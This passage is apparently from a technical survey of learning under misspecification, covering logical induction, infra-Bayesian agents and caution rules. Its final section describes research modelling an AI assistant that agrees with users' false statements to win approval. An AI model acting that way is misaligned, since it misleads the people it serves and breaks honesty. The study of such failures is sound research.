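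An agent can also forecast accurately while being wrong about causes. In one example, two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates because it gives enough prior weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its move. Each correctly predicts that the other will cooperate. They choose independently in every round, but each may conclude that its own cooperation causes the other's, and neither discovers the mistake because neither ever defects.

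### An agent that never stops adapting

Another response is to give up convergence as a goal. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't represent the best action for every situation, so it should keep adapting an approximate solution to its current circumstances. Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver showed in 2007 that continual adjustment can outperform any method that converges, even if the rules of the world never change.

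Suppose the world alternates forever between 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and 1,000 flips of one that lands heads 20% of the time. The learner can store only one number, its estimate of the probability of heads. If it averages all the data, the estimate converges to 0.5 and the learner loses 0.69 nats per flip. If it instead moves its estimate 5% of the way towards each new outcome (1 for heads and 0 for tails), the estimate never converges, but the learner loses only about 0.52 nats per flip. A learner that knew the schedule would lose 0.50.

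Solomonoff's mixture would learn the schedule, because a short program can generate it, and would then not need to keep adapting in this way. The reason to keep adapting therefore depends on the agent's limits as well as on change in the world. Adapting also helps only if the recent past is a good guide to the near future. If the world picked one of the two coins at random for each flip, constant adjustment would only add noise and raise the loss by about 0.013 nats per flip.

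An observer who knows the schedule and the learner's rule can predict a good deal about this learner, even though its estimate never converges. The estimate will spend about half its time near 0.8 and half near 0.2, with a typical error of about 0.06. After each switch, it will take about 35 flips on average to come within 0.1 of the new value. Flips more than 100 steps back have less than 1% of the total weight, so the learner's starting belief soon becomes irrelevant. To predict the estimate at a given time, the observer needs the recent data but not the whole history.

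These predictions depend on knowing how the world changes. If the world is too large for either the learner or the observer to model, the observer can still work out how quickly the learner forgets, because that depends only on the learner's update rule. Any guarantee about the learner's accuracy would have to come from a bound that holds for every sequence.

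## A reasoner that predicts facts it cannot yet compute

Probability theory requires a perfect Bayesian to be certain of every provable mathematical fact. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit can't meet this requirement. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for such reasoners and an algorithm that satisfies it. A reasoner can meet the standard without having a true hypothesis, as long as no program in a large class can make unlimited money by betting against its beliefs.

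### A market in logical sentences

Each day the reasoner expresses its beliefs by setting a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a 75% probability of being true. The daily price lists make up the *market*. A theorem prover, called the *deductive process*, keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.

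A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It is *efficient* if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders can depend on all prices so far, including today's, but must vary continuously with them, so they can't jump when a price crosses a threshold.

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, and the theorem prover has settled only some of them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the sentences proved so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all such assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it, and the reasoner is then called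 a *logical inductor*.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, every share is worth $1, and the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If the theorem prover has established "A or B", then ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 under every assignment of truth values consistent with that result.

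### How the algorithm finds each day's prices

The orders depend on the prices, and the prices must take account of the orders. Both conditions can be met because the orders change continuously with the prices. Suppose that at a price of p one trader wants 3 × (0.8 − p) shares of a sentence and another wants 0.2 − p, where a negative number means a sale. The orders cancel at p = 0.65, where the first trader buys 0.45 shares and the second sells 0.45.

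On day n, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader, and scales down their orders so that none can lose more than a set budget.
2. It adds these orders together, giving the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b).
3. It searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars under any assignment of truth values.

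Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined order would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. The theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined order buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't make a profit. Fractions close enough to those prices satisfy step 3.

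The combined order therefore gains less than $1 over all days. If one efficient trader exploited the market, its gains, multiplied by its fixed weight, would grow without limit, while the others' weighted losses could never exceed $2. The combined order would then eventually gain more than $1, which is impossible, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

### Why prices converge

The price of each sentence must converge. If it didn't, it would fall below some level, say 40 cents, and rise above a higher one, say 60 cents, infinitely often. A trader could then repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, earning at least 20 cents each round. Because the trader never holds more than one share, its net worth would never fall below −40 cents, and it would exploit the market.

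This trader switches abruptly between buying and selling, which the rules forbid. In the actual proof, it buys gradually, for example as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and sells gradually between 55 and 60. It still earns at least 10 cents a round. The one-share limit also matters, because a trader that bought ten shares in one round, a hundred in the next and a thousand after that would risk ever larger losses, and its profits would not count as exploitation.

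Mathematicians use the same argument to prove that a bounded martingale converges. In that proof, the gambler cannot expect a profit according to the learner's own probabilities, which doesn't help if those probabilities are wrong. The learner with the tied coin hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75 was nearly certain of each in turn, infinitely often, and a trader who bought and sold its beliefs would have become arbitrarily rich. A logical inductor's prices prevent a trader from actually making that profit, so the proof that they converge needs neither the qualifier "almost surely" nor an assumption about whose probabilities are right.

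The limiting prices are also *coherent*, meaning they obey the laws of probability. The prices of provable sentences tend to $1 and those of refutable ones to $0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the price of "A or B" tends to the sum of their prices. Any lasting violation would let a trader collect a fixed profit every day. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1. If its price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, and so on, acquiring unlimited shares for at most $1 in total.

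### What prices reflect before the proofs arrive

A logical inductor often doesn't have to wait for a proof to assign an accurate probability to a provable sentence, although waiting for proofs would be enough to reach the correct limits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, gives the intuition that if the prices did not reflect a pattern that some efficient method can detect, a trader could use that method to exploit them.

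A very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, even though the axioms can't prove this as a general rule. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down for each n, but proving it may require running the program for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sentence's price on day n still tends to $1 as n grows. The prices of the three possible outputs also approach a total of $1, even while the correct output is unknown.

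Forecasts are also unbiased in a limited sense. Take a sequence of sentences, one per day, each of which the axioms settle. Let an efficient rule give the nth sentence a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, possibly using the prices, with weights that add up to infinity. If the weighted average error,

Σ wₙ × (price of sentence n on day n − its truth value) ÷ Σ wₙ,

converges, it converges to zero. If it doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

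Garrabrant and colleagues use an example to show why the second case is necessary. Sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and those in each block are all true or all false, depending on a digit that no efficient trader can predict. A price of 50 cents is therefore reasonable for each sentence. But the latest block always makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the share that have been true at the end of each block is either at least about 90% or at most about 10%. The forecasts look badly calibrated then, although no efficient method could have improved them. The average error does converge to zero if the weights pick out sentences so far apart that an efficient program can work out each answer before the next forecast.

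### Digits that no efficient trader can predict

The Ackermann function, Ack(n, n), grows so fast that it equals 61 when n is 3 but is far too large to write out in full when n is 4. Let the nth sentence be "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7". A program can write this sentence down quickly, but calculating the digit, though possible in principle, would take an infeasible amount of time.

Suppose a tenth of these sentences are true, and the same proportion holds in every infinite subset that an efficient rule can select, even a rule that uses the prices. The price of the nth sentence on day n then tends to 10 cents. If it kept falling below 7 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the theorem prover to settle the sentence, and then buy the next. A hundred purchases would cost at most $7 and pay about $10. A trader that sold shares would profit in the same way if the price kept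 rising above 13 cents.

An observer can therefore forecast, without calculating any digit, that for large n the price will be close to 10 cents on day n and will eventually go to $0 or $1. The 10-cent forecast would fail for the sentence "the nth digit of π is a 7", because a program can calculate that digit in time polynomial in n and efficient traders would push the day-n price towards the correct $0 or $1.

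The forecast also rests on an assumption about π. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer use binary digits of π in the same way in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), and they knew of no proof that guessing the nth digit better than chance takes at least on the order of n steps.

### What a limit leaves open

The guarantees don't constrain the reasoner's beliefs on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the market would still meet the criterion if every price were set to zero on day 23. The same is true of the first trillion days. Someone who knows only that a reasoner is a logical inductor therefore can't infer anything about what it believes today.

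There is also no program that can compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price is within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do in general. The method would be to search for a proof and, in parallel, for a margin and a day past its deadline when the price is still too low. One of the searches would always succeed, because an unprovable sentence has a limiting price below $1.

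The algorithm is also infeasible, because its search for prices checks every assignment of truth values to the sentences in the day's orders, and 100 sentences have about 10³⁰ assignments. It also cannot focus on a question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it with Solomonoff's theory, as an ideal that might inspire practical methods. They suggest limiting it to a narrow subject, using a set of very fast traders and finding prices approximately, but leave open whether this would work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, expresses the hope that improved versions of the model could contribute to a theory that predicts the results of some machine learning experiments without anyone running them.

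A reasoner restricted to logical sentences could still predict observations. Its basic sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image, with the deductive process reporting what the camera recorded, although Garrabrant and colleagues don't develop this idea. They prove that, for bits the axioms don't constrain, the limiting prices give every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction C of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it. A forecaster using these prices therefore has a total log loss at most ln(1/C) above the mixture's. However, no program can calculate the limiting prices exactly, and the theorem doesn't bound the loss from using the prices of a given day.

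### What replaces the hypothesis class

In logical induction, efficient traders have the role that hypotheses have in Bayesian learning. A hypothesis must give a probability to everything the learner might observe, whereas a trader can be useful by using a single fact, such as that a sentence and its double negation should have the same price. The Bayesian's log-loss bound limits how far the learner can fall behind each hypothesis, and the logical induction criterion similarly limits how much each trader can win, whatever the theorem prover reports. Both limits hold even if no hypothesis or trader is a true description of the world.

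The class of traders can still be too small, so that errors persist because no trader in it can profit from them. If the only traders were those that buy low and sell high, prices would have to converge, but the price of "1 + 1 = 2" could stay at 30 cents forever. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their method also works for a less extreme restriction, to traders whose running time is at most proportional to n, but loses some of its guarantees. Suppose that deciding the nth sentence takes about n² steps, and that no faster program can tell the answers from fair coin flips. The price on day n would then tend to 50 cents, whereas the full class of efficient traders would drive it towards the right answer. None of the restricted traders could detect this error, so their trades would not reveal it to the reasoner.

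A larger class of traders requires a reasoner with more computing power than any trader in it. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". At a lower price the sentence is true, so traders can profit by buying it, and at a higher price it is false, so they can profit by selling. Its price on day n tends to 50 cents as n grows. If an efficient trader could calculate the price exactly, it could determine whether the sentence was true and would push the price towards $0 or $1. Efficient traders must therefore be unable to calculate the exact prices. Like the predictors in the previous section, the reasoner is outside the class it is compared with, but unlike them, it can be run as a program, at least in principle.

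### From beliefs to actions

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that, because of counterfactuals, an agent can't simply choose the action with the highest expected payoff according to a logical inductor's prices. To compare actions, the agent needs beliefs about what would happen if it took an action that it won't in fact take. Once the theorem prover has ruled that action out, the logical induction criterion no longer guarantees sensible probabilities conditional on it.

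Their alternative applies to an agent that faces a series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Before each decision, every hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward, and the agent makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. Oesterheld and colleagues call it a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
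- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis by following its advice, and the total shortfall of rewards below promises in those tests must grow without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent can either bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0, or take a sure payment, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. If a hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount, its promise is always met, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high. If the agent can't predict the digits, the promise of a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5 is also met on average. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.3 and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6, and by the first condition the agent must earn an average of 0.55.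 To do so, it must bet in nearly every round where the sure payment is 0.3 and take the payment in nearly every round where it is 0.6.

The testing condition would also lead the central bank that never pegged its currency to try a peg, if some hypothesis recommended pegging and correctly predicted its average payoff. That prediction would stay higher than what the bank was getting, so the bank would have to test it, and the results would confirm it. But the theory accounts only for the reward in the current round, so an agent that follows it may run a test that does lasting damage.

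Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent using an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises. The auction is related to recent algorithms for the robust decision-makers described in the next section. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do, and far less than a logical inductor. However, its guarantees can take extremely long to apply, because each hypothesis pays its bids from a limited allowance. In the paper's example, the ith hypothesis on the list receives 1/(t × i²) in round t, so the thousandth would need about e^500,000 rounds to save enough to outbid a rival that always bids 0.5.

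When two of these agents play each other, an observer can predict a minimum reward for each but often not how they will behave. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, each can secure 1 per round by defecting, and each will average at least that in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every pattern of play that gives both players more than 1, including cooperation in every round, some pairs come arbitrarily close to it.

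## An agent whose hypotheses are sets of distributions

A hypothesis can be true without being complete. For example, "It rains on at most 40% of June days" may be true even if nobody can give the exact chance of rain on any of them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning from such partial hypotheses. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the theory is meant to analyse learners that cannot assume the environment is in their hypothesis class.

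An *imprecise hypothesis* gives, for each action, a set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. In each round the actual distribution may be any member of the set, and which one it is can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent values each action by the lowest expected reward its set allows, and takes the action with the highest value. That highest value is the hypothesis's *maximin value*.

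### A sure payment and a gamble

Suppose an agent chooses in every round between a sure payment of 0.45 and a gamble that pays 1 or nothing. Its only hypothesis is that the gamble's chance of paying may move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The gamble's expected payoff is 0.4 in the worst case, so the agent always takes the sure payment.

A Bayesian who is certain that the chance is fixed at 0.5 always gambles. A second Bayesian thinks the chance is fixed somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely, and chooses whatever looks best for the current round. It also gambles at first but can later switch. The table shows their long-run average rewards.

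| Actual chance that the gamble pays | Worst-case agent | Bayesian certain of 0.5 | Bayesian that estimates the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 for 1,000 rounds, then 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Always 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The estimating Bayesian assumes that the chance is fixed, which is false in the second row. After the first 1,000 rounds it is confident that the chance is about 0.6, and it keeps gambling for roughly 3,000 more, until the overall average drops to 0.45. It loses 0.05 a round over that period, or 150 in total, which cancels its earlier gain of 150. So in the long run it does as well as the worst-case agent in the second row. It does much better in the first row, unless early bad luck drives it to the sure payment, where it learns nothing more about the gamble.

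*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that when each round's set of distributions depends only on the current action, a very simple method eventually achieves the maximin value. The method takes the action with the best average so far and occasionally tries the others, less and less often.

Imprecise hypotheses help more when a precise hypothesis wrongly links the payoffs of different options. For example, the patient seller that never stopped experimenting kept earning −1.3. The hypothesis "a price of 0 earns at least −0.3 on average" is true and does not restrict what other prices earn. A seller guaranteed to average at least nearly that much could not have stayed at −1.3.

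In the table's last row, the chance of 0.3 lies outside the worst-case agent's interval, but this does no harm because the agent isn't relying on the gamble. If the chance rose to 0.8, the agent would miss out on 0.35 a round and never find out. A wrong interval does harm when the agent relies on it. If the sure payment were only 0.35, the agent would gamble, expecting at least 0.4. If the chance then fell to 0.3, it would earn less on average than the sure payment, but it would keep gambling because it has no other hypothesis to turn to.

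### A floor under total reward

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent with many imprecise hypotheses, which has to learn which of them it can rely on. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An environment is *consistent* with a hypothesis if, after every possible history and for every action, the true distribution of outcomes belongs to the set that the hypothesis allows. The regret against a hypothesis over T rounds is

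regret = T × maximin value of the hypothesis − expected total reward,

in whichever consistent environment makes this largest.

The agent's earnings are compared with what the hypothesis guarantees, which may be much less than the best action would have earned. In the example, the guarantee is 0.45 a round even if the gamble pays with probability 0.6 in every round. Appel and Kosoy chose this standard over the usual one, the best policy in hindsight, because in some problems the regret against that policy grows exponentially with the number of steps per round.

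The guarantee still needs a form of realizability, in that at least one hypothesis must be consistent with the environment. This is much weaker than the usual requirement, because the hypothesis can leave open how other people or machines will behave, even if they adapt to the agent. Several hypotheses can also be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them must do nearly as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

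Suppose the agent in the example also considers the hypothesis that the gamble's chance of winning never falls below 0.5. If this hypothesis is true, the agent must average a reward of about 0.5 or more in the long run, so it can no longer always take the sure payment. But if the chance is always 0.6, the agent can average 0.5 by gambling in only one round out of three. An observer can therefore predict a minimum reward, as with the bounded agents in the previous section, but not how often the agent will gamble.

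### What the agent should try next

An agent that took only the sure payment would see the same data whether or not the gamble was good. It could therefore forgo 0.05 a round forever under the second hypothesis. To avoid this, it has to gamble sometimes, and the *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how much reward it must give up to explore in this way. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the coefficient for precise hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy extended it to imprecise ones.

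The coefficient depends on the agent's current forecasts and a tolerance ε. Under a random mix of actions, a hypothesis is hard to tell apart from the forecasts if the forecast for each action is close to some distribution that the hypothesis allows, with an average squared Hellinger distance of at most ε². The shortfall for such a hypothesis is its maximin value minus the reward that the agent forecasts for the mix. The coefficient is the largest shortfall among these hypotheses, under the mix that makes this largest shortfall as small as possible. If the coefficient is low, there is a mix that, for every hypothesis, either has a forecast reward close to the hypothesis's maximin value or produces data that would distinguish the hypothesis from the forecasts. In Appel and Kosoy's version the cutoff is gradual, so hypotheses slightly beyond the tolerance still count in part.

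Their algorithm plays the mix that achieves this minimum in every round, and its regret satisfies

regret ≤ 2T × coefficient + bound on over-optimism + 2Tδ.

The second term limits how far the agent's forecast reward can exceed the reward it gets, and δ is the probability that the bounds on its forecasts fail. The tolerance shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so if the coefficient is proportional to ε, regret grows roughly as √T and the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

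Appel and Kosoy also prove a partial converse. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T raised to a fixed exponent less than one. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and good enough forecasts are available, their algorithm achieves such a bound.

One of the two cases they work out is *robust linear bandits*, in which Z numbers describe each hypothesis and determine, for every action, linear equations that the outcome distribution must satisfy. Kosoy (2024) analysed this setting in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* as a two-player game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary picks a permitted distribution. The regret bound in that paper grows as Z²√T, and the new one grows as Z√T. Both bounds also contain a factor of √W, where W is the number of equations, and two constants that describe the geometry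 of the sets.

The other case is *tabular reinforcement learning*, where an agent moves between S states using A actions, in T episodes of H steps each. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound was of order H²(SA)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes under the new bound and eight times as many under the old one. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states. With 10 states, 2 actions and rewards on the same scale, it drops below the old one only after roughly 20 million episodes, if the hidden constants are similar.

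### What the guarantee implies about beliefs

The algorithm gets its forecasts from a kind of prediction market, as logical induction does. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the hypothesis's set. Another, pessimistic bettor profits if the agent receives less reward than forecast. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then profit indefinitely, so the forecasts must stay close to the set of every true hypothesis and can't be too optimistic for long.

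For 100 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 1%, the total squared Hellinger distance between the forecasts and a true hypothesis's set is at most ln(2 × 100/0.01) = 9.9. Spread evenly over the rounds, a total of 9.9 is equivalent to misjudging a nearly fair coin's probability of heads by about 4.5 percentage points each round. Total over-optimism is at most about 470, or an average of 0.047 per round.

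The forecasts don't have to approach the true probabilities. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an action that pays 0.8 on average and a true hypothesis that it pays at least 0.7. An agent that keeps forecasting 0.9 is perfectly accurate by the standard of this hypothesis, since 0.9 is in the permitted range. They therefore need a separate bound on optimism, which for precise hypotheses would follow from accuracy. The accuracy bound also weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so it barely constrains the forecasts for actions the agent avoids.

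An agent can also earn good rewards while its forecasts are wrong. The Bayesian that estimated the gamble's chance matched the sure payment over 4,000 rounds. But over the last 3,000 rounds it forecast a total of about 277 more than it received, because its estimate fell only slowly from 0.6 to 0.45 while the true chance was 0.4. Appel and Kosoy note that for an agent that forecasts by averaging past outcomes, such over-optimism can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

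The algorithm discards any hypothesis whose accumulated distance from the forecasts exceeds the bound, and a true hypothesis survives with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If it has discarded every hypothesis, the whole class is therefore probably wrong, a warning that a Bayesian posterior doesn't provide. If some hypotheses survive, the class may still be wrong, since the forecasts may happen to stay near a false hypothesis.

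### The first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent. It can average over some uncertainties with ordinary prior weights and take the worst case over others. Its memory is a list of *evaluators*, each made up of a probability distribution, a scale and an offset:

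value of a plan = scale × expected reward under the distribution + offset.

The agent judges a plan by the lowest value that any of its evaluators gives it. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent keeps the reward they would have brought by adding it to the offset. This is meant to ensure that the plan that was best before the observation is still best afterwards. With a single evaluator, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian, and its results in four test problems exactly matched a Bayesian's.

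In one experiment, which resembles the gamble, two options give rewards with probabilities that may change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always takes the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst it earns 0.3 a round less than the first option would have given, whereas always taking the first could fall short of the second by 0.5 a round. The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, which makes them easy to beat. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second option. Their agent never switches to the first, however often it gives a reward, and they consider this correct because an adversary might be setting a trap.

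The agent has more to learn in the main experiment. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the option with the higher chance of reward also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The reported figures are for runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of this catastrophe each time. The infra-Bayesian agent learns the reward probabilities as usual but takes the worst case over whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table choose whichever option looks best at the time.

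| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

(Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.)

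The agent's advantage is protection against a bad prior, since a Bayesian with the right prior does equally well in the risky worlds. A Bayesian with the wrong prior has almost no way to learn of its error except through the catastrophe. Randomizing its choices with Thompson sampling barely helped this Bayesian, which had a median regret of 595.2.

In the mostly safe worlds, a median regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent took the worse option in 99 rounds out of 100. Each of those choices adds 0.4 to its regret if the world is safe, while each choice of the trapped option adds 9.6 on average if the world is risky. Ignoring what the agent might learn, caution gives lower expected regret if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. Someone who is sure that the probability is well below 4% should prefer the Bayesian agent, but someone who has no idea what it is has a reason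 to accept the infra-Bayesian agent's higher regret in safe worlds.

A last experiment uses *Newcomb's problem*, where the agent can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that contains 1. A predictor puts 10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent takes only the closed box whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy. The agent already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tests its decision rule rather than its learning.

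### Caution that depends on the fit

A different approach is to start from ordinary precise models and become cautious only if they fit badly. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, argues that an agent without any such concern can do worse in the long run than an available safe option, as the Bayesian certain of 0.5 did. The agent in this theory evaluates an action as follows:

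value = Σ posterior probability of model × min over p of (expected payoff under p + KL(p ‖ model) ÷ λ).

For each model, an imaginary adversary may replace the model's distribution with another distribution, p, subject to a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between them. The number λ is the agent's concern for misspecification. If λ is near zero, the penalty for changes is very large and the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. If λ is very large, the agent considers only the worst outcome that its models allow.

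The agent sets λ from the data it has seen. It takes the log-likelihood of the data under the best distribution in a much wider class, subtracts the log-likelihood under its best model, and divides the difference by the product of a constant c and the number of rounds. A smaller c makes it react more strongly to poor fit.

Suppose such an agent faces the gamble, and its only model is that the gamble pays with probability 0.5, when the true probability is always 0.4. The agent prefers the gamble to the sure payment of 0.45 as long as λ is below about 0.4. Each gamble adds 0.020 nats on average to the evidence against the model, so with c = 0.02, λ would reach about 1 if the agent always gambled. At that λ it would value the gamble at only 0.38, so it switches to the sure payment once λ passes about 0.4. The model predicts the sure payment perfectly, so λ falls during these rounds until the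 agent prefers the gamble again. In the long run the agent gambles in about 40% of rounds and earns an average of 0.43 per round. With c = 0.005 it gambles in about 10% of rounds and averages 0.445.

Lanzani proves that this pattern is general. For any chosen margin, a small enough c keeps the agent's long-run average payoff at most that margin below the highest payoff that any single action guarantees. With the same c, an agent whose models are nearly correct loses almost nothing more than a correctly specified Bayesian might lose by never trying a better action. If a rule makes the agent's concern for misspecification eventually negligible or overwhelming relative to the average log-likelihood gap, one of these two guarantees fails in some problems.

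These rules also lead to different predictions if the agent settles on an action that its models don't fit perfectly. If the agent is too lenient towards its models, that action is part of a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as it would be for an unconcerned Bayesian. If it is too demanding, it ends up preparing for the worst outcomes its models don't rule out. In between, it stays moderately cautious, and an observer can calculate how cautious from how well the best model fits. The agent's behaviour may also never settle, and Lanzani suggests that cycles like the one above could explain why central banks alternate between aggressive and conservative policies.

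None of this improves the agent's beliefs, which still follow Bayes' rule and concentrate on the best-fitting models. Caution can even make a mistake worse. The buyers who didn't realise that sellers of better goods ask for more were already bidding too little. If they start to distrust their model, staying out of the market looks even safer, because its payoff is certain. The theory also assumes that the agent cares only about the current round.

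### Which sets to choose

Lanzani's agent needs only one number to control its caution, while an infra-Bayesian agent needs suitable sets of distributions. If the sets are too narrow, they exclude the truth and the guarantee no longer applies, but if they are too wide, the guarantee is weak. Earlier work on robust planning faced the same problem, and *Beyond Confidence Regions* reports that the usual statistical method of constructing the sets leads to overly conservative decisions.

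An agent can include many sets of different widths and learn which ones hold. This takes little extra data, since doubling the number of hypotheses adds only ln 2, or 0.69, to the bound on inaccuracy, but it takes a lot of computation. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem over actions and hypotheses in every round, and they leave open whether any fast algorithm achieves regret of order √T in the tabular case. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small hypothesis classes and problems in which actions don't affect later rounds.

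Simple partial hypotheses can sometimes be quite useful. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a sequence that has a 1 at every position not divisible by a square larger than 1, and a 0 everywhere else. Its example of a precise learner considers only environments with finitely many states, none of which describes the sequence. But the hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0 is simple and true. It allows 1s at two thirds of positions, and they occur at about 61%. If 1s are bad for the agent, preparing for the worst case under this hypothesis is only slightly too pessimistic.

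The same essay nevertheless calls the general guarantees "pretty weak", partly because they allow an agent to do badly after good luck. If the gamble pays with a chance of 0.6 for the first 1,000 rounds, an agent that took it is 150 ahead of the sure payment, and a lower bound on total reward allows it to lose all 150 later. The essay gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and expects everything it can't model to go as badly as possible. One day the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. The worst case under its hypotheses would not include such luck, so what the agent does next hardly affects its regret under any of them, and it can touch the stove and still have low regret.

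A natural repair is to add hypotheses that limit how bad the unmodelled part of the world is on average, but it is hard to choose the period to average over. Ever longer runs of bad luck will eventually violate a limit for any fixed period. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life might take half of that life to test.

Imprecise hypotheses also don't help with irreversible mistakes. Suppose one hypothesis implies that action A leads to permanent success and action B to permanent failure, and another implies the reverse. Then no policy has low regret under both hypotheses.

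## An AI assistant with a wrong model of human approval

Language models sometimes endorse a user's false statement instead of correcting it, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu et al., 2026) argues that this can be optimal for an assistant with a wrong model of what users approve of. The paper looks for Berk–Nash equilibria, in which the assistant's behaviour is optimal under the beliefs that best fit the data this behaviour produces.

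In their model, a user says something false, and the assistant either agrees or corrects the user. The user then approves or disapproves, and the assistant tries to get as much approval as it can. Suppose users approve of 80% of corrections and 60% of agreeing answers. An assistant that knew these rates would always correct the user.

The assistant's hypotheses have a single parameter, θ:

- chance that the user approves of agreement = θ
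- chance that the user approves of a correction = 1 − θ

The assistant therefore treats approval of one kind of answer as disapproval of the other. The true approval rates add up to 140%, but under every hypothesis they add up to 100%, so every hypothesis is wrong.

### What the assistant comes to believe

Under these hypotheses, approval of agreement and disapproval of a correction both have probability θ, so they count as the same evidence. Call either of them a point for agreement, and call the other two outcomes points for correction. The assistant's data are then like flips of a coin with unknown bias θ, and the best-fit θ is the long-run share of points for agreement. If the assistant has agreed in a share *a* of its answers, this is

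best-fit θ = 0.6a + (1 − 0.8)(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.4a.

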